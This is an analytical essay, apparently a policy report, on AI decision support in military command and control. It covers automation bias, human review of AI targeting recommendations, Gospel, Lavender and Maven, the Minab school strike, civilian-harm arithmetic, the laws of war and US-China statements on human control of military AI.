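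The difference had no observable effect on the players' overall strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy with economic, military and other pressure, and their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes in the third round, the group that didn't know about its AI responded with significantly more conventional force. These players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", partly to make up for what they didn't know. The other group chose more limited strikes.

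CSIS concludes that AI may be as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but 29 people is a small sample for that conclusion. Even if 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other had favoured a forceful response, a test with about 15 people in each group would usually have missed the difference. The one significant result is also uncertain, because CSIS describes about six comparisons. If none of the differences were real, there would still be a roughly one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant (1 − 0.95⁶). The games also tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not the effect of the rival having more or less of it, and they did not examine how players would use their own AI's advice.

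### Does trust pass through three stages?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers a theory that could explain both the Patriot crews' trust and the players' doubt. Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. People first expect more from it than it can deliver, which leads to automation bias. Disappointment or accidents then create a "trust gap", in which people trust it too little even as it improves. With more experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability.

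Horowitz calls his model "notional", and there is evidence for each of its stages but little evidence that they occur in sequence. He uses the Patriot accidents to illustrate overtrust. For undertrust, he cites a survey in which soldiers preferred air support from piloted aircraft to support from drones, even when both had the same capabilities. He also cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available. Neither example of undertrust shows that people had trusted the new technology too much beforehand. Horowitz also draws on the "hype cycle", a model from business of how enthusiasm for new products rises and falls, but notes that some products, such as DVD players, did not follow it.

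In his experiment with Kahn, people with the least experience of AI relied on it less than those with a little more, which suggests a different order, with distrust coming before overtrust. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people as they gained experience. The Patriot is also an awkward example of early enthusiasm, since it had already been used in the 1991 Gulf War.

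Calibration requires feedback, which some jobs provide much more readily than others. Soldiers on a firing range get feedback immediately, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles have no real attacks to learn from. Software updates can also change the kinds of mistakes a system makes, so experience with the old version may mislead users. Some nuclear crews may therefore never reach the third stage, however long they use AI.

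### What makes review effective

A reviewer needs information that did not come from the system under review. The AI researchers in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise generally thought that using an algorithm to suggest a hypothesis was easier to defend than using it to confirm one, because somebody still has to check the suggestion. To catch omissions, staff also need to examine data the system did not flag, such as a random sample of the images it dismissed.

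The time each check takes limits how many decisions people can review properly. If an independent check takes ten minutes, a 20-person Maven cell can complete 120 an hour, or 12 per cent of the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. The commander would have to slow down, find more staff or let most decisions through without a proper check. Disputed reports about Israeli strikes in Gaza describe reviews that lasted only seconds.

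Better AI can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system is right 99 per cent of the time, and a reviewer rejects half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer rejects 104, only five of them correctly. The reviewer may well learn to stop objecting, even if the five errors they caught would have killed people.

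Training can counter automation bias if it includes realistic failures. A headquarters could insert known errors into exercises, so that officers practise finding them and commanders learn how many go unnoticed. The flight-simulator research suggests that the exercises should include events the machine fails to report, because general warnings about the bias did not reduce errors of omission.

Reviewers must also be free to reject the system's advice. Petrov could report a false alarm despite the evidence on his display, but an officer ordered to follow the system can't do the same. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can direct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior commanders. Less formal pressure can have a similar effect. If an officer can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a report to reject it, approval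 will be more tempting when time is short.

### Advice on going to war

These conditions are hardest to meet when a national leader has to decide whether to start a war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that AI will inevitably play a more direct part in such decisions, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. They worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluency for careful judgement and defer to it more readily. Over time, advisers who rely on such systems may also lose the skills to question them.

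Erskine and Miller doubt that a human in the loop is enough if that person can't understand or audit the advice. They also question whether there will be a single loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate poorly and may each use AI in their own way. A president could receive several conflicting assessments, or one agreed summary that hides the conflicts. Erskine and Miller think this would make the advice harder to understand. But disagreement between independent systems could warn a president that one of them is wrong.

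Their article introduces a collection of studies that disagree about the likely effects. Vold thinks AI could help tired commanders by narrowing and ranking their options, while Renic fears it will weaken their moral judgement. Heng recommends training decision-makers and changing the institutions around them to discourage groupthink. Sienknecht proposes an oversight body whose members would take responsibility for decisions that AI has shaped. These arguments are mostly about institutions that do not yet exist, so there is little evidence of how well they would work.

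An oversight body could test systems and set rules before a crisis, but would probably have little time to investigate a particular recommendation during one. The president would still depend on the briefing, which would be a useful check only if it showed where the agencies disagreed and whether those that agreed had relied on the same model or data.

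## Faster target selection and the protection of civilians

AI affects civilians mainly through decisions about what to attack, which an army at war makes hundreds of times a day. The Hamburg experts expected AI in C4ISR to weaken humanitarian principles. Since they answered, Israel and the United States have both used targeting software in large bombing campaigns, in Gaza and in Iran.

### How the software can weaken each rule

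The principle of distinction is harder to apply to people than to tanks. Members of armed groups often wear no uniform, so an army has to infer who they are from whom they call, where they sleep and how often they change phones. Software can score a whole population on such patterns. But a fighter's brother, landlord and doctor may call him as often as his comrades do, and they are civilians unless they join the fighting.

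Civilians greatly outnumber fighters, so even a small error rate can put many civilians on a target list. Suppose 2 million people live in a territory, 30,000 of them fighters, and a program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. It flags 27,000 fighters and 19,700 civilians, so 42 per cent of the people on its list are civilians. To bring that share down to 10 per cent, the program could flag only about 0.15 per cent of civilians.

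The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel and the United States have not ratified it, though the Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for doubt, so someone must decide whether an AI system's score of, for example, 0.8 is enough to justify killing a person.

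Proportionality requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Software needs a common measure, and the simplest is a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target. Such a limit can be useful for deciding when a strike needs approval from someone more senior, as American forces have done. It becomes dangerous when officers treat it as the number of civilians they may kill. If the limit is ten deaths for any junior fighter, a strike expected to kill nine civilians passes whether the fighter is a cook or is about to fire a rocket, although the military advantage is very different.

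The count of residents can also be wrong for almost every house, even when the total for the neighbourhood is accurate. If half the families have fled, a program might halve the estimated number of residents in every house and list a home for ten as containing five. But families usually leave together, so most such homes contain either ten people or nobody. An attack on a home with all ten people inside would then fall within a limit of six deaths, because the program counts only five.

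Precautions are weaker when officers have less time to verify each target. The precautions that are feasible depend on the circumstances, and soldiers under fire may have only seconds, but a government planning a bombing campaign against buildings sets its own pace. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours, which 63 people could complete in one eight-hour shift, far fewer than the 2,000 people who handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003. Commanders can therefore use faster software without rushing the checks, unless they use all the time it saves to attack more targets.

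Responsibility is harder to establish when nobody can explain why the system chose a target. An officer can report that a man scored 87 but may not know which of several hundred signals produced the score. Fault is also spread among the analyst who left a record unchanged, the engineer who set the threshold, the commander who set the pace and the officer who clicked "approve". A war crimes prosecutor generally has to prove that a particular person acted knowingly, intentionally or recklessly, but each of them may have behaved reasonably given what the others supplied. The state is still responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, but that does little for the victims if it refuses to publish what happened.

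### How the software could spare civilians

People make all these mistakes without AI. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, as saying that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software could check these assumptions, for example by comparing a target's database entry with recent satellite images and alerting staff when a playground has appeared at a site listed as a barracks.

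AI could also look for civilians who arrive after an officer has approved a strike. The Belfer Center group describes systems that detect them by combining many sensors with analysis of people's behaviour. These systems can also recognise the symbols that mark humanitarian sites and pause an attack when they detect a risk. If a bus turns onto the road beside the missile launcher four minutes after approval, a program that watches only that road might notice it even if a tired officer watching several screens does not.

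Despite its worries, the ICRC accepts that careful use of decision-support software could help armed forces obey the law. Its examples are software that gathers public information about where civilians are, and software that recommends the weapon and method of attack likely to harm the fewest civilians.

Faster analysis could also lead to calmer decisions. A commander who gets an answer in five minutes instead of an hour can spend the other 55 minutes watching the target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armed robots might behave better than frightened soldiers because they do not have to shoot first to protect themselves. Decision support offers a milder benefit, which is to give a frightened crew a second opinion. However, the crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people despite a correct identification.

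Digital systems could make responsibility clearer, because they can record which image an officer saw, for how long, and what the software recommended. Investigators rarely have such a complete record of decisions made over the radio.

These benefits depend on what armed forces ask for. Lewis says that militaries rarely request features to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

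Performance in the field also limits automatic targeting. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that it captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Missing a tank does not itself kill civilians, but an army that misses half its targets will be tempted to accept weaker evidence, which would put more tractors and buses on its target list.

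Overreliance on software that warns of civilians near a target can reduce its benefit without eliminating it. Suppose officers working alone miss 30 per cent of the civilian groups near a target, and the software misses 10 per cent. If their errors are independent and both keep looking, together they miss only 3 per cent. If the officers stop looking and trust the software, they miss 10 per cent, which is still better than the 30 per cent they missed alone. But if dust and rubble cause the software to miss half the groups, officers who trust it will do more harm than they did without it.

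### More accurate strikes and more mistakes

Both the hopes and the fears can be right about the same system, because accuracy is a rate and harm is a total. The number of mistaken strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the share that are mistaken:

| Situation | Strikes | Share mistaken | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| With AI, same number of strikes | 100 | 5% | 5 |
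| With AI, ten times as many strikes | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

In the last row, mistaken strikes have risen fivefold even though accuracy has improved. To carry out ten times as many strikes without making more mistakes, the military would have to cut its error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

The comparison with 100 strikes is fair only if the military would have stopped at 100 without AI. If it would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, at an error rate of 10 per cent, it would have made 100 mistakes, and the software cuts that to 50. AI therefore reduces the number of mistakes if the military would otherwise have carried out more than 500 strikes, and increases it if the military would have carried out fewer.

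AI-assisted strikes are most likely to replace less accurate ones when the list of targets is fixed. An air force that has already decided to destroy 40 airfields will attack them with or without better software. An army that can locate a single mortar may fire one guided shell at it instead of shelling the whole district. In both cases, better information can save lives. A short, intense campaign could also prevent deaths by ending a war sooner, but only if the enemy gives up.

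AI is more likely to add strikes when a shortage of targets was limiting the campaign. If analysts used to produce ten targets a day and the air force could attack 200, a program that produces 200 removes the limit. The extra targets are also likely to be worse. Suppose the software ranks 1,000 candidates by the strength of the evidence, and 50 of them are wrong but only one of those is in the top 100. The other 900 then contain 49 mistakes. They will probably also include less important targets, so there is less military advantage to justify the civilian deaths.

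Attacks on lawful targets also kill bystanders, so mistaken strikes account for only some civilian deaths. Suppose a mistaken strike kills five civilians on average and a correct one kills two. At a 10 per cent error rate, the average is 2.3 civilian deaths per strike. Halving the error rate lowers it only to 2.15. If warnings that civilians are present also halved the deaths from correct strikes, the average would fall to 1.2. In this example, the warnings save far more lives per strike than more accurate target identification does. But if the number of strikes rose from 100 to 1,000, total civilian deaths would still rise from 230 to 1,200 despite both improvements.

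### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has publicly acknowledged using Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, its new machine produced 100 a day, and the army attacked about half. At the old rate, one day's list would have taken two years, so most of the new targets must have been additions to what the old method would have produced.

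By the IDF's count, it attacked about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or roughly 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it attacked between 5,000 and 6,000, or about 110 a day. Gospel does not explain the whole increase, because Israel would have bombed Gaza more heavily than in 2014 whatever software it had. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the government had set out to destroy the group.

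Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, a system that marks people instead of buildings, comes from anonymous testimony. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, partly from signs such as frequent changes of phone or address. They also said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

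According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was correct in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed staff to rely on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

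One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The 20-second check might remove from the list a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it would not help a man who had inherited a fighter's phone.

If officers checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate was probably between about 7 and 13 per cent. It is less certain what they counted as a correct identification. The officers said that commanders changed the score a person needed to be marked, and that police and civil defence workers sometimes resembled militants in the data. If the army lowered the threshold after the test, the 90 per cent accuracy figure no longer applied. If that figure did apply to all 37,000 people marked, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The number of these people who were killed cannot be worked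 out from this figure, because Israel has not disclosed how many people on the list it attacked.

The reported rules on bystanders could have done more harm than errors in identifying targets. The officers told Abraham that early in the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and that the army accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. They also said the army often attacked men at home, and that a program estimated how many people were inside from the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If the army attacked 100 men identified as junior militants at home and killed the full 15 bystanders allowed each time, 1,500 bystanders would die. An error rate of 10 per cent in identifying the targets would add ten men who were not militants to that toll.

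The IDF denied much of this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm case by case, not by category.

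Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with earlier Israeli statements. In a 2023 lecture that the Guardian reported in 2024, the head of the AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit said machine learning had helped find Hamas members by their resemblance to known members. He also said that people made the decisions. The lecture concerned the 2021 war, so it supports the claim that Israel has had such software, but not the claims about 20-second reviews or permitted deaths. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but only Israel has the records that could confirm or refute them.

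The Belfer Center group describes Gospel and Lavender as systems for "high-precision targeting". Precision here can mean either hitting the chosen target or correctly identifying a military target. A guided bomb that hits the chosen building is precise in the first sense, even if the man inside is a civilian.

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. Maven's large part in the campaign as a whole is therefore well established.

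On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports 123 children killed, while KEYT, citing Iranian state media, reports 168 children and 14 adults. The research group Airwars spent months recording the victims' names and ages from public sources, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

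The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Evidence that the building had become a school had therefore been freely available online for about nine years.

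President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. In March, an American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Around the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school can lose its legal protection if soldiers fight from it, but not merely because it is next to a military base. Officials later described the strike as a case of mistaken identity.

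### What caused the strike?

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg in September. They said the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Some intelligence analysts had noticed changes at the site, but nobody had updated the database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav) adds that Bloomberg pointed to drastic cuts in the teams responsible for protecting civilians.

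The sources disagree about how much the software mattered. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited people who blamed humans. Reviewers who had only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An analyst could have compared new satellite images with old ones, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that.

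However, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final decision, but he did not claim direct knowledge. Even if a human did, the software could still have contributed.

These accounts are compatible, because Maven may have worked as its designers intended and still helped cause the strike. Semafor reports that the system reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. If the database entry was wrong, faster planning left fewer chances for someone to check a recent photograph before the error reached a missile crew. The same error could have led to the same strike without AI, as stale records have in earlier wars, so Minab does not prove that the software made the difference. It does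 show that a quick review offers little protection when the reviewer sees only the incorrect record.

Minab also fits the argument that AI could protect civilians. A program that compared the images of every site on the list with those from ten years earlier could have flagged the new walls, entrances and playground before the war began. There was time to run such a check and have someone review the results, because the building could not move and the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack.

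The Minab strike hit a building full of children and killed about 156 people. The total number of mistaken strikes that day is unknown, but if this was the only one among 1,000 targets, the error rate was 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the harm a single mistake can cause.

The campaign gives little reason to think that many strikes in a short time will end a war quickly. Strikes on 13,000 targets in the first month did not end this one. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Yet in late November, almost nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Nobody can know how long the war would have lasted with fewer strikes.

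### The Pentagon inquiry and the UN findings

The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers complain that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. An official told KEYT that the inquiry was delayed because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In an Associated Press reconstruction published in July by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

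Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished. The public account of AI's role therefore still relies on anonymous officials describing a document that few people have seen.

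In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the nearby compound. This does not mean that the attackers knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify it as a school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness.

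The mission's report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called in March for a war crimes investigation, saying that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions.

### Does AI-supported targeting need new law?

The main legal debate is about whether rules written for human decisions are enough when software speeds up and multiplies those decisions. Nobody in that debate claims that AI is exempt from existing law.

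The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but for decision support it has so far issued 16 preliminary recommendations. These include rigorous testing and legal review, reliable data, users who can challenge the output, training on automation bias, and reviews after attacks. It also warns that software cannot make an unlawful targeting policy lawful and will only repeat the harm faster and on a larger scale. If Israel did allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, for example, perfect identification by Lavender would not have made that policy lawful.

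The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo worry more about how speed affects judgement. In a 2024 essay on the "need" for speed and a longer article the following year, they argue that international negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons and left decision support largely unregulated. They think the duties of verification and precaution depend on people having the time and habit of thinking about each attack. A person who approves one machine recommendation after another may satisfy the formal requirement for a human decision without exercising judgement.

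Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of armed conflict, takes a more permissive view. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), he treats such systems as tools whose lawfulness depends on how armed forces use them. An attacker has the same duty to verify a target whether the information comes from a spy, a satellite or an algorithm. A commander who relies on a system known to be unreliable, without checking its output, can break the existing rules, so on this view AI does not need separate rules.

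The Minab strike gives this position some support. The law already protected the school, and the UN mission reached its finding of recklessness without having to establish how Maven works. A better rule would not have corrected the database. The obstacle so far has been enforcement, because the government that carried out the strike also controls the evidence.

But the existing rules deal poorly with large numbers of strikes. The law mostly judges attacks one at a time, by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, and it does not punish honest and reasonable mistakes. If a military makes 1,000 strikes and 50 are mistaken, each of the 50 may be excusable. The military could obey the law throughout and still kill several times as many civilians by mistake as it did when it made fewer, less accurate strikes.

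Those who think existing law is enough can answer that it also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, so a commander who learns that one strike in twenty hits the wrong target should slow down or change the procedure. That argument works only if commanders learn about the errors. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Armed forces could start to address this without a treaty by requiring a recent image of every fixed target before a strike and, after the strike, an independent assessment of who died.

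## Why incentives for caution differ between nuclear crises and targeting

A government that fires nuclear missiles because of a false alarm will probably suffer nuclear retaliation. When an air force bombs a school by mistake, nearly all the victims are on the other side. Self-interest alone can therefore make a government careful about nuclear alarms, while care in choosing targets also depends on law, conscience or political pressure. This may help explain why AI in C4ISR could be good for crisis stability and bad for humanitarian principles, as the Hamburg experts expected.

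| | Nuclear warning | Target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | A few serious alarms in decades | Sometimes more than 1,000 a day |
| Time for each | Minutes, limited by the missile's flight | Seconds to weeks, mostly at the attacker's choice |
| Who suffers from an error | Both countries | Mainly the other side's civilians |
| How soon the error is noticed | Within about half an hour, if leaders wait | Often months later, or never |
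| Does the rival want to prevent it? | Yes | Only in part |

Nuclear alarms are rare, so each serious one gets the attention of senior people. A targeting cell may handle hundreds of cases in a shift, and no single one stands out. But having so many cases also makes it possible to measure errors and learn from them. Independent assessors who examined 100 randomly chosen strikes could estimate a 5 per cent error rate to within about four percentage points, whereas no nuclear command can measure how often it would miss a real attack. If somebody looks for targeting errors, they should therefore be easier to reduce.

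Nuclear rivals want each other's warning systems to work, because one side's mistake could destroy the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. A country under air attack wants its civilians to survive, but it does not want to improve the enemy's targeting in general. It could give the attacker a list of schools and hospitals, but the attacker may suspect that some of them are barracks, and the country may fear that the attacker will use the list to find targets. In Syria, the UN gave Russia the coordinates of hospitals, and some of those hospitals were later bombed.

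### What a check is worth

Suppose an extra check costs a military c in time and missed opportunities, and lowers the chance of an error by d. An error costs the military's own side s and costs other people h. The military gives other people's losses a weight of w, where 0 means that it ignores them and 1 means that it counts them as its own. The check is worth making when

d × (s + w × h) > c.

If waiting for a second sensor does a country 1 unit of harm but lowers the chance that it mistakenly launches a nuclear weapon by one in 1,000, and retaliation would do it 100,000 units of harm, then waiting prevents an expected 100 units of harm to that country, so even a government that doesn't care about foreigners should wait.

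Now suppose that spending half an hour verifying a building also does the military 1 unit of harm, and lowers the chance of a mistaken strike from 10 to 5 per cent. A mistake does the military 4 units of harm, through a wasted missile and bad publicity, and does the people in the building 100. A purely selfish military gains only 0.2 from the check, so it skips it. The check becomes worthwhile once w exceeds 0.16, so the military has to give foreign civilians some weight, but less than it gives its own people.

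AI can raise or lower c. A program that compares old and new pictures of every target might lower c to 0.1, and then even the selfish military would run the check. But faster software raises c for checks done by people. The US Army's goal for Maven implies 72 seconds per decision, so half an hour spent checking one building uses up the time for 25 decisions.

### Do militaries pay for civilian deaths?

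A military that kills foreign civilians sometimes suffers serious consequences itself. In a 2010 study of the war in Afghanistan, Luke Condra and colleagues estimated that when NATO-led forces caused two civilian casualties, a typical district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. Their commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses in July 2009, partly because he thought civilian deaths were creating new insurgents. The UN mission counted 596 civilians killed by pro-government forces that year, down from 828 in 2008. The order covered only half the year and other things changed too, so it may not explain the whole fall. But it shows that a military can decide to protect foreign civilians out of self-interest.

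Those reasons are strongest when an army needs the support of the people it lives among. An air force bombing a country it doesn't intend to occupy has less to lose. Its government may still lose allies, votes or the cooperation of its soldiers, but these losses come late and depend on the public learning what happened. Almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still had not published its findings.

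A wasted missile is a more immediate loss, since a modern cruise missile costs about $2 million. But saving expensive weapons doesn't always protect civilians. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army dropped cheaper unguided bombs on junior militants to save its precision weapons.

Fear of retaliation can also restrain an attacker. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep obeying a treaty after an opponent broke it.

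A targeting error can provoke retaliation against the side that makes it. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and both countries abandoned their remaining restraint about bombing cities. Britain could retaliate because its bombers could reach Berlin. Hamas has no air force, so fear of an equivalent response could do little to restrain Israel in Gaza. The incentive for care is therefore weakest when one side is much stronger than the other, although that is also when the stronger side has the most freedom to slow down.

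### When nuclear governments prefer speed

Self-interest does not guarantee nuclear caution either, because a government can lose by waiting if the attack is real. Suppose it puts the chance of a real attack at 1 per cent. If its missiles are in silos and it would lose 50,000 by waiting during a real attack, the expected loss from delay is 500, which exceeds the benefit of 100 in the earlier example. If its submarines are safe and it would lose only 50, the expected loss is 0.5. Both governments fear destruction, but only the one with safe submarines has reason to wait. This is why confidence in a second strike matters so much to how governments use AI in warning.

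The argument also assumes that the rival can retaliate. A nuclear-armed state that mistakenly attacked a country without nuclear weapons would not face destruction in return, although it might face other penalties. If tracking ever became good enough for a disarming strike, the attacker would have much less selfish reason to worry about false alarms.

Even the superpowers, which could destroy each other, accepted considerable risk. Both kept the option to launch on warning. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, but it never opened. A shared interest makes cooperation possible, but governments may still neglect that interest when relations worsen or other goals seem more urgent.

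### The stability–instability paradox

If nuclear war becomes less likely, conventional war may become more tempting. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in his 1965 essay *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. When both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither can credibly threaten to use them over a minor attack, so an aggressor may feel safe enough to launch one. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox.

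Suppose a government would gain 10 from seizing a strip of territory and lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. If it thinks the attack has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 20, so it does not attack. Better warning systems on both sides might cut that chance to 0.05 per cent. The expected loss would then fall to 5, and the attack would look worthwhile.

The overall danger of nuclear war can then rise as well. If the two countries used to have one clash a decade and now have five, each a quarter as dangerous, the risk per decade rises from 0.2 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

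The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. But the political scientist S. Paul Kapur reads the case in almost the opposite way, arguing that Pakistan acted boldly because the real possibility of nuclear war held back India's stronger army and drew in foreign mediators. On his account, making nuclear weapons safer would have made the attack less attractive.

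Statistical evidence doesn't settle whether the paradox holds. In a 2015 study, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found no significant difference between pairs of nuclear-armed states and other pairs in how likely they were to fight at low levels of violence. There are few nuclear-armed pairs, so a real effect could easily go undetected. It is reasonable to treat the paradox as a risk that depends on the countries involved rather than as a law.

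### How fast conventional strikes can cause a nuclear crisis

Conventional strikes can also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Staff officers planning strikes on a nuclear-armed country normally check whether any target might be part of its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association warns that decision-support software trained on incomplete data could underweight this risk and so recommend attacks on nuclear command posts that nobody meant to threaten.

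Speed makes the problem worse even if the software makes mistakes no more often than people do. Suppose one target in 200 has a nuclear role the attacker has failed to recognise. At 20 strikes a day, the attacker hits such a target once every ten days and has some time to notice the enemy's reaction. At 1,000 strikes a day, it hits five within hours, and the enemy may reasonably conclude that the attacks on its nuclear system are deliberate.

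In such a war, a targeting error endangers the attacker as well as the people at the target. A selfish military would then have good reason to slow down and check. But that reason would apply only to sites that might be nuclear, and mistakenly attacking a primary school would still do it little harm.

A fast campaign can alarm countries outside it. The Arms Control Association expects that if a military shows in a regional war that it can hunt down mobile launchers with drone swarms, other nuclear powers that rely on such launchers will consider putting more warheads on missiles they can fire on warning. The campaigns against Iran's launchers fell well short of that, but other governments will have studied them closely.

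### What governments have agreed about nuclear weapons

If these incentives matter, rivals should find it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons than on targeting, and so far they have. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

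The two governments' statement on human control of missile launches is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles, so the promise was easy to make. The statement also set up no inspections and did not define human control.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments went further on communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. None of the published points mentions human control or the military use of AI. Still, an incident channel might be useful if, for instance, a software fault sent one country's drone over the other's missile base.

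The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. After returning from the trip, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026) that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

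Taken literally, Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima statement, since it would apply to every air strike as well as to nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a low standard. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target would meet it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

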